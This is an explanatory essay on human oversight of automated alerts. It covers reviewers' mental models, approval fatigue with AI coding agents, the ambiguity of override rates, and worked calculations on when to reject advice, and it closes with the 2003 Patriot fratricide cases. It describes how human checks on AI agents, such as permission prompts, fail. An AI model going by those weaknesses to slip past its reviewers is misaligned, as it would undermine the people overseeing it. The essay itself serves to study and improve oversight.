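# Human oversight of automated alerts: what reviewers must understand to reject a system's advice

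## The reviewer's task and the terms used to describe it

In human oversight of automated alerts, a machine flags a case, often with a proposed response, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal. Air defence crews work this way with radar tracks, nurses with patient monitors, control-room staff with plant alarms, and programmers with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps of a task on their own. An *alert* is a signal from an automated system that a case needs attention. The *reviewer* is the person who accepts the alert, rejects it or escalates it to someone else. People who run a plant, a vehicle or a weapon are *operators*. To *override* is to reject, reverse or stop what the system recommends or is doing.

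Human review is only worth having if reviewers can tell bad advice from good. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research in computer security, concludes that the evidence does not yet support leaving security-critical decisions to AI alone. It credits human analysts with judgment about context and with recognising threats unlike anything in the system's training data. Whether a reviewer can tell bad advice from good on a given shift depends on what they know about the system and on how much time and information the job allows.

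### One alert, from detection to consequence

A *security operations centre* is a team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and investigates security alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months inside one at a large university. Two of the researchers worked shifts there as analysts, and the team built an AI assistant called the Companion, which six other analysts used on 108 real tickets.

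One ticket began when a Windows computer contacted a public website that tells visitors their own internet address. A lot of harmless software does this, but so does malware that steals information and reports where its victim is, and the contact triggered a detection rule for that pattern. On a typical ticket, the Companion looks up the outside address in reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and traces that machine to a device and an owner, all of which an analyst would otherwise do by hand. It then drafts a report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. The researchers sorted the verdicts into benign, uncertain and malicious. Many other systems output a numerical score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold.

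This draft incorrectly labeled the alert malicious. The alert included a link to a known malware sample to document why the rule exists. The draft presented the sample as if it had been found on the computer, even though it also reported no matching activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. The Companion could only read data, so nothing would have happened automatically. But if the analyst had signed the draft, it would have put a false infection on record, and in a workplace that acts on such records, someone might have lost a working computer for the day.

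To reject the draft, the analyst needed some idea of how the system reached its verdict. A *mental model* is a person's working understanding of what a system takes in, how it decides, where it fails and what it will do next. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, uses a narrower definition that centres on how inputs become outputs. Here the useful part of the model would be knowing that text in the alert's reference section can leak into the findings. The analyst also needed *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In this case, that meant noticing that the computer showed no trace of the malware, seeing that this made an infection doubtful, and foreseeing what an escalation would set off. A reviewer can have one without the other, since someone who knows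 the software well may still misread what is happening on the network.

How much the reviewer has to do depends on the *degree of automation*, which is how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, the system does itself. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1, the computer offers no help, and at level 10, it acts and ignores the operator. At level 4, roughly where the Companion sits, the computer suggests one action. At level 5, it carries out that action if the operator approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the operator vetoes it in time.

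### Approving, watching and working through a queue

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from level 5 to level 6, one of nine on the scale, changes the kind of role the person has. They distinguish the roles by what happens when the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the process stops, and a switch if it continues, able to redirect the process but not necessary to it.

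A programmer who approves each action of an AI agent is a gate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop before running a command and ask for permission. Because the agent waits, the reviewer in principle has unlimited time to refuse, but the programmer has other work to finish, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of such decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. The reviewer has only the text of the command and whatever they remember of the plan behind it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that a considered answer requires judging the step as an expert in the task, following a plan with many stages, and keeping track of what the agent has already done. They argue that present interfaces do not support this work, and that users drift into "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close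 attention to what they approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls step-by-step approval of a long agent task impossible by construction. That seems too strong, since people already approve tasks this way, but it is doubtful whether their approvals amount to oversight. Baum and Laux hold that a person who approves everything without judging it is not an overseer.

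A person who watches a running system and can stop it must act between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. When a car brakes automatically in an emergency, that time is too short for anyone to intervene, and Baum and Laux point out that people can influence the braking only beforehand, by adjusting its thresholds. The Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 after misclassifying their tracks. Its crews take on the watching role when they switch it from semi-automatic to automatic mode. A watcher may have plenty of information on display but has to be looking at the right display at the right moment. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated operators struggled to monitor a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. People become worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*.

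Some people choose to move from approving each step to watching the system, which need not mean they supervise it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often when something looks odd.

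Analysts in a security operations centre mostly work through a queue of finished alerts. The time each case gets depends on the length of the queue and the number of staff. *Utilisation* is the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up. If a ticket needs ten minutes, forty tickets fill 83% of an eight-hour shift, and forty-eight fill all of it, leaving no time for a difficult one. Half of the Companion's tickets took 11.5 minutes or less from loading to closing, including interruptions. A queue reviewer usually has the best access to information of the three, with time to run another search or ask a colleague.

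An override may come too late to affect the case under review. On four tickets that the Companion classified as malicious and the analyst as benign, the firewall had already dropped the traffic. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. Their feedback can improve later answers, but the students have already read the ones being reviewed. Baum and Laux therefore treat periodic review as a control on the system's future behaviour, except when an organisation holds decisions back until someone has reviewed the batch, because an override can then still change those decisions.

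### Where degraded conditions come from

Conditions are *degraded* when the system's inputs or reliability are worse than normal, or when the reviewer has less time, has worse information or is less alert than normal.

**Bad inputs.** Suppose a temperature sensor in a chemical plant sticks at its last reading while the vessel heats up. The control system still treats the vessel as cool, so its recommendations fit the old temperature. A lost connection does less damage if the reviewer can see that data is missing. On 12 of the 108 tickets, the Companion's lookups came back empty, and analysts filled in the missing device, user or payload details by hand. Hawley and colleagues cite a worse possibility, raised by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, that an automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault and keep the indicators steady until it is too late to act. The display then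 looks normal, so the reviewer has to know what feeds it.

**Cases unlike those the system was built for**

The Companion's verdict was uncertain on 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the default web address of a service that opens a tunnel into a private network. Each alert looked anomalous on its own, but tunnels are ordinary on a university network, where students run their own devices. No database the Companion could query contained that fact. The "uncertain" verdict gave analysts a cue to question the alert, which a confident wrong verdict would not have done.

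A reviewer may be short of time, information or sleep. A nurse who answers a monitor at five in the morning, on a third consecutive night shift and with another patient waiting, sees the same alarm as the day staff but has less time and attention to give it. Repetition alone may also weaken review. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, once in each session, replace the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Such a command is a *seeded fault*, an error placed in the work on purpose to train reviewers or to measure whether they catch it.

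The sources can also make one another worse. A network outage may cause lookups to return no data and set off a burst of alerts about machines that have stopped reporting. Reviewers then have less time for each alert when they need more.

### Four outcomes, and what an override rate leaves out

Advice is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows or rejects it.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
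|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct action | Mistaken override: a real problem goes unanswered, or a needless action goes ahead |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error | Successful override |

A *commission error* is following wrong advice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors fall outside the table because there was no advice to reject. However, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, count a failure to act on an accurate signal as an omission, and such a failure would belong in the top right cell.

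An override takes several steps, and any of them can fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In its example, a radiologist spots a false finding in the AI output, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. A radiologist who spots the error but lets it pass as harmless falls in the same cell of the table as one who never looked.

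Two terms describe why people make commission errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without adequately checking it against other evidence. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers disagree about how to recognise complacency. Some infer it only when a reviewer has missed a failure, but Merritt and colleagues object that this comes close to defining complacency by its result. Others compare the reviewer's rate of checking with an optimal rate. This is fairer to the reviewer, since someone with other duties and a highly reliable system may be right to check it rarely and may still miss the one failure, but it requires working out the optimal rate.

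Mistaken overrides, in which a reviewer rejects a correct alert, deserve more attention than they get. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security system with a detection probability of 0.984 and a false-alarm probability of 0.143, and analysts who correctly confirm 90% of the real attacks they review. If the analysts review 12% of alerts, overall detection is 0.971 and the false-alarm probability is 0.126. If they review every alert, the false-alarm probability falls to 0.007, but detection also falls to 0.885, roughly 0.984 × 0.90, because they reject a tenth of the true alerts along with nearly all the false ones. The model assumes the 90% rate and keeps it constant regardless of workload, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it in a real team.

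Organisations can rarely fill in the whole table, because they seldom learn which advice was right. What they can count is how often reviewers say no. That number mixes two cells:

override rate = (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected) + (share of advice that is right × share of right advice rejected)

An override rate of 3% can result when a system is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer catches every error. The same rate can result when the system is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer catches 15% of the errors and never rejects good advice, or when the reviewer rejects 3% of all advice at random.

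Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, as Anthropic says, so users could be reviewing carefully and finding little to reject. The approval rate alone can't show whether they would reject a prompt when they should. In tests with seeded faults, where the right answer was no, testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) across all sessions. Anthropic published this result in support of replacing most prompts with its own automatic classifier. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had no project of their own to lose, so real users may well do better.

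A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Analysts struck out the Companion's recommended action on 34 of 108 tickets, and Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' edits as some reassurance against overtrust. But on two of the 34, someone had already taken the action, and no independent analyst reworked the tickets to establish who was right. Every change the researchers saw to a recommendation was towards doing less, which could reflect good local knowledge of a network full of harmless oddities or a wish to clear the queue.

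### What each kind of evidence can answer

The counts that organisations keep are ambiguous, so judging a form of oversight requires several kinds of evidence. Theory, beginning with Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills people need when the automation fails, explains why a reviewer might be unable to reject bad advice, but does not show how often this happens. Accident investigations reconstruct what particular people saw and believed before a disaster, but because they examine only failures, they cannot show how often reviewers in the same position judged correctly.

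Experiments can fill in the bottom row of the table because the researcher plants the wrong advice and knows where it is. They can test whether a change in reliability, workload or display lets more errors through, though the sessions are usually short and the stakes modest. Field studies show how people treat alerts in real work, but mostly without a record of which alerts were correct. Studies that follow workers over months or years can test whether skill and understanding fade. Training trials test whether a particular kind of teaching helps people reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. Staffing calculations estimate whether reviewers have enough time to check anything.

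## The theoretical case: why rejecting advice takes a model of the system

The best-known theoretical argument about supervising automation is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, where operators watched an automatic controller and took over when it failed. Bainbridge defined an irony as a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Her main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operators.

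### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with "an arbitrary collection" of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and they often get little help with them. They have to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

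Taking over requires skill, and automation has removed the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring an automated process may perform like a novice. If the readings swing after he takes over, he will struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs more skill than he would in normal operation.

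Many reviewers never operate controls, and for them the points about knowledge matter more. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that people would understand or remember classroom theory without practice. Learning the current state of a process also takes time. Manual operators might come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their supervisors had gained as manual operators, which the next generation of supervisors would not have.

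An alarm can replace constant monitoring of a plant, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task" for a more fundamental reason. The plant's owner installed the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, faster and with more variables. The operator cannot recheck those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment that was too weak to make a decision should be strong enough to overrule it.

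Much of this argument is reasoning, with only a few studies to support it, and the claim of impossibility seems too strong. Reviewers only need to judge better than the machine in some cases, provided they can recognise those cases. The claim would hold if they had to judge better in general.

### When the weaker judge should overrule the stronger

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose an aid labels each alert real or false. It is right 95% of the time in normal mode, but in 5% of cases a fault such as a lost data feed reduces its accuracy to 60%. The reviewer, judging alone, is right 80% of the time in either mode. Within each mode, the reviewer's errors are independent of the aid's.

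When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If *a* is the aid's accuracy and *r* the reviewer's, then

P(aid is right, given disagreement) = *a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]

In normal mode this is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or 83%. In degraded mode it is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 27%. The table shows the same results as counts. Its last row adds a status flag that appears in 90% of degraded cases and, mistakenly, in 5% of normal ones.

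| Disagreements per 10,000 cases | Aid right | Reviewer right | Share in which the aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | 1,805 | 380 | 83% |
| Degraded mode | 60 | 160 | 27% |
| Both modes together | 1,865 | 540 | 78% |
| Flag showing, either mode | 144 | 163 | 47% |

A reviewer who cannot tell the modes apart knows only that the aid is right in 78% of disagreements, and so should defer. Always following the aid gives 9,325 right answers in 10,000, compared with 8,000 for the reviewer alone. A reviewer who uses the flag to tell the modes apart should override the aid when the flag is showing, because the aid is then right in fewer than half of disagreements. When the flag is not showing, the aid is right in 82% of them, and the reviewer should still defer.

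The gain is small. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer makes 163 successful overrides and 144 mistaken ones, a net gain of 19 right answers. Normal cases are so common that about half of all flags are false. If the flag appeared in only 1% of normal cases, the gain would be 76, and a reviewer who always knew the mode would gain 100. If it appeared in more than about 6.3% of normal cases, the reviewer would do better to ignore it. Deferring is also better, even when the flag is showing, if a mistaken override does over 13% more harm than a commission error.

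A reviewer who knows what the flag means gets the 19 extra right answers, while one who has never learned it stays at 9,325. One who overrides just as often, but at random, loses 169 right answers. *Overriding more* is therefore poor advice for someone who can't tell the cases apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the loss from following an AI at the wrong rate from the loss from failing to distinguish situations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide. By that standard, a reviewer who has no flag and follows the aid's wrong advice in degraded mode has still made the right choice.

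*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) states a general condition for worthwhile overrides, called Human Correction: the AI must be wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with the person against it. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person overall, and the final decision never departs from an answer they both gave. The paper proves that the pair then does better than either member alone if and only if Human Correction holds. Overriding when the flag is showing meets this condition, since 163 of 307 overrides succeed (53%). Overriding on every disagreement fails it, since only 22% succeed.

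They also examined seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. Radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer 440 times, and they were right in 202 of those cases (46%). Their final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. Endoscopists judging colorectal lesions were right in 954 of 1,205 such cases (79%), and their final decisions were more accurate than the AI alone, but they were already more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice. These counts show how well clinicians chose which advice to reject, but only an experiment can test whether understanding the system helps them choose.

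### What the model has to contain

Mauro says in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that airline pilots must know how the automation obtains information, what it controls and what its targets are. To reject alerts, a reviewer doesn't need to know how engineers built the system but does need to know five things about it: its inputs, its decision rule, its blind spots, its modes and the effect of an override. Someone reviewing alerts from a bedside monitor that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood needs to know all five.

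| Part of the model | On the oxygen monitor | A mistake made without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A clip shines light through a fingertip, and cold hands or movement can spoil the signal | Treating a false low reading from a cold hand as real |
| Decision rule | The monitor averages several seconds of readings and sounds an alarm below a set limit | Expecting the alarm the moment oxygen falls |
| Blind spots | A standard clip cannot distinguish blood carrying carbon monoxide from blood carrying oxygen | Accepting a normal reading after a house fire |
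| Modes | The signal may be weak, or a colleague may have paused the alarms | Taking silence as good news |
| Effect of an override | Silencing the alarm lasts a short time, but a new limit stays until someone changes it | Switching off later warnings along with this one |

The weak-signal message serves the same purpose as the flag in the calculation. A nurse who knows it means the number is unreliable will warm the hand or move the clip before acting on the number. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to single the message out from the others on a crowded screen.

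Mauro points out that stored knowledge is only a framework. Pilots must also fill it with current information, which means knowing where to look, looking there, reading the display correctly and relating it to what they intend to do. A wrong model can produce the same surprise as a sound model filled with outdated information. Better training may correct a wrong model, but a pilot who understands the automation and has missed a mode change may need a better display.

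A reviewer's model of the system can be rough. Campagner and colleagues call a practical grasp of a system's strengths, limits and typical failures a "theory of machine", which can be useful without being technically accurate. One rule of thumb about reference text would have been enough to make an analyst doubt the Companion's false malware verdict. Such a rule works only until the software changes, so someone has to tell the analysts when that happens.

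### Could independent evidence or a reliability figure do instead?

If a monitor signals that a patient's heart has stopped while the patient is sitting up and talking, a nurse can reject the alarm without knowing anything about the monitor. Strong independent evidence sometimes removes the need for a model of the system, and theory supports this. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that one safe way to divide the work is to let one party decide by default and the other override only when certain.

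Certainty is a hard standard to meet. The probabilities in the analysis are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 95% probability happen 95% of the time. Yet a person who is 95% sure may be right much less often when the machine disagrees. In the worked example, where errors are independent within each mode, a reviewer who cannot tell the modes apart should override the aid only if their accuracy is above 93.25%, the aid's average accuracy.

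The reviewer must also know that the evidence is independent, which requires knowing the system's inputs. The Companion treated a linked malware sample as if it had been on the computer. An analyst who looked the sample up again would have confirmed that it was malware but learned nothing about the computer. Searching the computer's logs for matching activity was an independent check. An analyst needs some idea of where the draft got its finding to know which check to use.

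A reviewer who is right 80% of the time, and knows only that the aid is right 93% of the time, has no reason ever to reject its advice. Even with a separate probability for each alert, the reviewer may not be able to tell when to reject it. Suppose the aid gives 100 alerts a 70% chance of being malicious, the reviewer gives 150 alerts a 20% chance, and both are calibrated. Thirty alerts are in both groups. All 30 could be benign, if the aid's other 70 are all malicious and the reviewer's other 120 include 30 malicious ones. All 30 could also be malicious, if the aid's other 70 include 40 malicious ones and the reviewer's other 120 include none. The stated probabilities are accurate in both cases, but the reviewer should reject the aid's advice on those 30 alerts in the first case and follow it in the second.

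Peng and colleagues study fixed rules that turn the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. They prove that such a rule never does worse than the least accurate party only if it always defers to the same party, except in ties or when another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities or trusting the more confident party can therefore do worse than the least accurate party. Methods that succeed in other settings rely on the parties' errors being independent or on knowledge of how those errors are correlated. A reviewer with a mental model of the system can have a rough version of that knowledge, because they know which kinds of cases the system judges less accurately than they do.

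Figures tied to recognisable conditions are much more useful. "Right 60% of the time when this light is on" would let the reviewer in the example make the correct choice without knowing the mechanism. That figure is already part of a mental model, since it identifies a mode and a weakness. But such figures cover only conditions that someone has foreseen and measured. Bainbridge made the same complaint about operating procedures, which cannot cover every possibility and so leave operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

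### When the reviewer sees the same bad data

The most damaging objection is to the example's assumption that the reviewer is still right 80% of the time in degraded mode. A reviewer's judgment can fail along with the aid's. The stuck temperature sensor in the chemical plant, for instance, may feed both the operator's display and the control system.

Suppose the reviewer's accuracy in degraded mode also falls to 60%, with errors still independent. When the reviewer and the aid disagree in that mode, each is now equally likely to be right. When the flag is showing, the aid is right in 198 disagreements per 10,000 cases and the reviewer in 127. The aid is therefore right in 61% of these disagreements, and the reviewer should defer whether or not the flag is showing. With this flag, overriding improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right at least 76% of the time in degraded mode, so even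 a tired reviewer whose accuracy falls only from 80% to 75% should stop overriding.

Shared data also makes the reviewer and the aid fail together. Of the 500 degraded cases in 10,000, both are wrong in 40 under the original assumptions. If the reviewer's accuracy falls to 60% and errors remain independent, both are wrong in 80. If they instead always err together because they rely on the same sensor, both are wrong in 200. The reviewer then has no disagreement to prompt an override in these cases, and the aid's agreement feels like confirmation.

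*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading agreement between a doctor and an AI can be. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%. If the AI has only reread the scan that the doctor relied on and repeats the doctor's conclusion, the probability stays at 6.5%.

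*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, when overlap is moderate, a person who neglects it can do worse with a weak AI than with none, because counting evidence twice does more harm than the AI's new evidence does good. A stronger AI can add enough to outweigh that harm. When overlap is high, giving such a person AI assistance is never the best option. The person should decide alone if the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone if it is strong.

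The objection therefore rules out simply overriding the aid whenever the flag is showing. It also makes knowledge of the inputs more valuable, because a reviewer who knows that a flag means "shared sensor lost" can look for evidence elsewhere. Suppose the reviewer responds to every flag by checking a separate source that is right 90% of the time, and follows the result. That gives 111 more right answers per 10,000 than always deferring to the aid, compared with the original gain of 19, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer's unaided judgment. It does require a separate source and enough time for 925 extra checks. Bainbridge favoured wiring the main process readings directly to instruments and using software displays for the detail, partly because operators used to computer displays may lose them in an emergency.

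To make the best use of an AI's advice, a reviewer would need to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, and how the two sets of errors depend on each other. Amin and colleagues accept that people usually know far less than this. Often it is enough to know that one of these three things has just become much worse. But a reviewer who doesn't know whether they and the AI are using the same data cannot tell whether to override the AI or look elsewhere for evidence.

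### Knowing when to intervene and being able to

Recent frameworks for human oversight of AI require both knowledge and the ability to act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the situation, including the system's state, the risks, the available interventions and their likely effects. *Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which severe lack of sleep can take away. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk.

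They define moral responsibility by the first three conditions. On that view, a reviewer who had no means of knowing that an alert was wrong is not responsible for following it, even if the form has a box for their signature. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option" that gives the reviewer no causal power. A reporting requirement can be a less obvious obstacle. A reviewer who must file a report after each override may let the advice stand if they doubt they can justify rejecting it.

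*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides these requirements into smaller steps, all of which apply to the flag in the worked example. The system must display the flag in time, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to override, and overriding must be feasible at that moment. A hospital could teach every nurse what the weak-signal message means and get no benefit if nobody has time to move the clip.

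These frameworks are conceptual and can't be used to determine how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave the word "sufficient" vague on purpose, because the knowledge needed varies from one job to another. Their requirement is nearly circular, since knowledge counts as sufficient when it lets the person do the job. A calculation like the one above can make the requirement precise for a particular system, but only if someone has measured how often the system and the reviewer are right in each mode.

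Sterz and colleagues also compare their conditions with the European Union's AI Act, in the version the European Parliament approved in 2024. The Act's article on human oversight covers understanding a high-risk system's capacities and limitations, interpreting its output, and being able to override or stop it. They point out that the article's list of abilities omits understanding the system's input, which can matter just as much. An operator could interpret every recommendation correctly and still not realise that the recommendations relied on the same stuck sensor as the displayed temperature.

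## Accident investigations: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and two other cases

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US units fired Patriot air defence missiles in eleven engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two brought down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Army's inquiry reports are secret. Most public information about the crews comes from John Hawley, the Army psychologist who was lead author of the 2005 air defence primer and who read those reports for a review that began in 2004. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the results of the review, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) adds a personal account. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had doubted Patriot's automatic mode since the system's development and in 1992 wrote a warning about it that the Army did not act on.

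### Where the automatic mode came from

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the automatic mode's decision rules came from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been there, and the Army could tolerate a mistaken shot in a nuclear war.

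Patriot covers lower and more crowded air, where different kinds of objects are easier to confuse. Hawley's early work suggested that its rules were too *brittle* for use against aircraft, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to that mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. The Army left the war confident, despite anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

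During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. The coalition also had about 60 Patriot units, so several might track the same flight, and any of them could misclassify it.

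### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their radar display. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters, and this one appeared to be heading straight at them. The crew sent an electronic *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they destroyed a Tornado returning to its base.

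The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the rule that Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. Its criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from anywhere in the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been based on those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado beginning its descent fitted the criteria. They also included the lack of an IFF reply, and the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

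The crew's IFF query repeated an observation that Patriot had already used, so it was not an independent check. A missing reply was also weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If even one friendly aircraft in a hundred failed to reply, there would have been no reply from about 400 of the 41,000 flights.

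Better evidence existed, but the battery could not easily get it. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as friendly. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

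Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, because Patriot would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. Sources disagree on how long the crew could have waited. Hawley gives less than ten seconds for the decision, and the Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but that runs from the classification to the aircraft's destruction and so includes the missile's flight. The one-minute figure deserves the most weight because the British inquiry had witness statements from both countries. A minute would have been long enough for a crew who knew how loose the criteria were to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, but with ten seconds they could have done little except trust the display or risk their lives by ignoring it.

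### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. This made the human role a gate again, in Baum and Laux's terms, because the process stopped if nobody acted.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare for an engagement, but they were in automatic mode and already had a track classified as a ballistic missile, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for the target with its own seeker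 and found an F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The tactical director either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode, and he misunderstood what his own order would do. As with Mauro's pilots, training could help if he had never learned the order's effect, but if he forgot it, he needed a clearer display or an order whose wording matched its effect. The new safeguard had also made this mistake easier, because a single step now served as both preparation and permission.

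An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director. It held that after the launch he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and should have done so. Hawley calls this *hindsight bias*, judging a decision by what became clear only afterwards. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

His two accounts do not quite match. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and in 2017 that the track did not correspond to a real missile and the interceptor came across the aircraft by chance. If the later version is right, even a crew who checked the track carefully would have found no aircraft to identify. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators of these incidents often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

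### What the Army knew and the crews did not

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Engineers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and neither operator training nor battle procedures covered it. Hawley writes that people working on the system assumed operators could compensate for its errors, and that nobody tested whether they could. Crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

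The crews' training did not encourage them to doubt the system. The Army's inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills", and Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews became good at the routines and took this as proof that they were ready for combat. After 1991, the Army had also shortened training and reduced the experience level of its crews, and it tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but added that their training had focused on generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. The two inquiries' findings are consistent if the crew met the Army's standard but that standard was too low.

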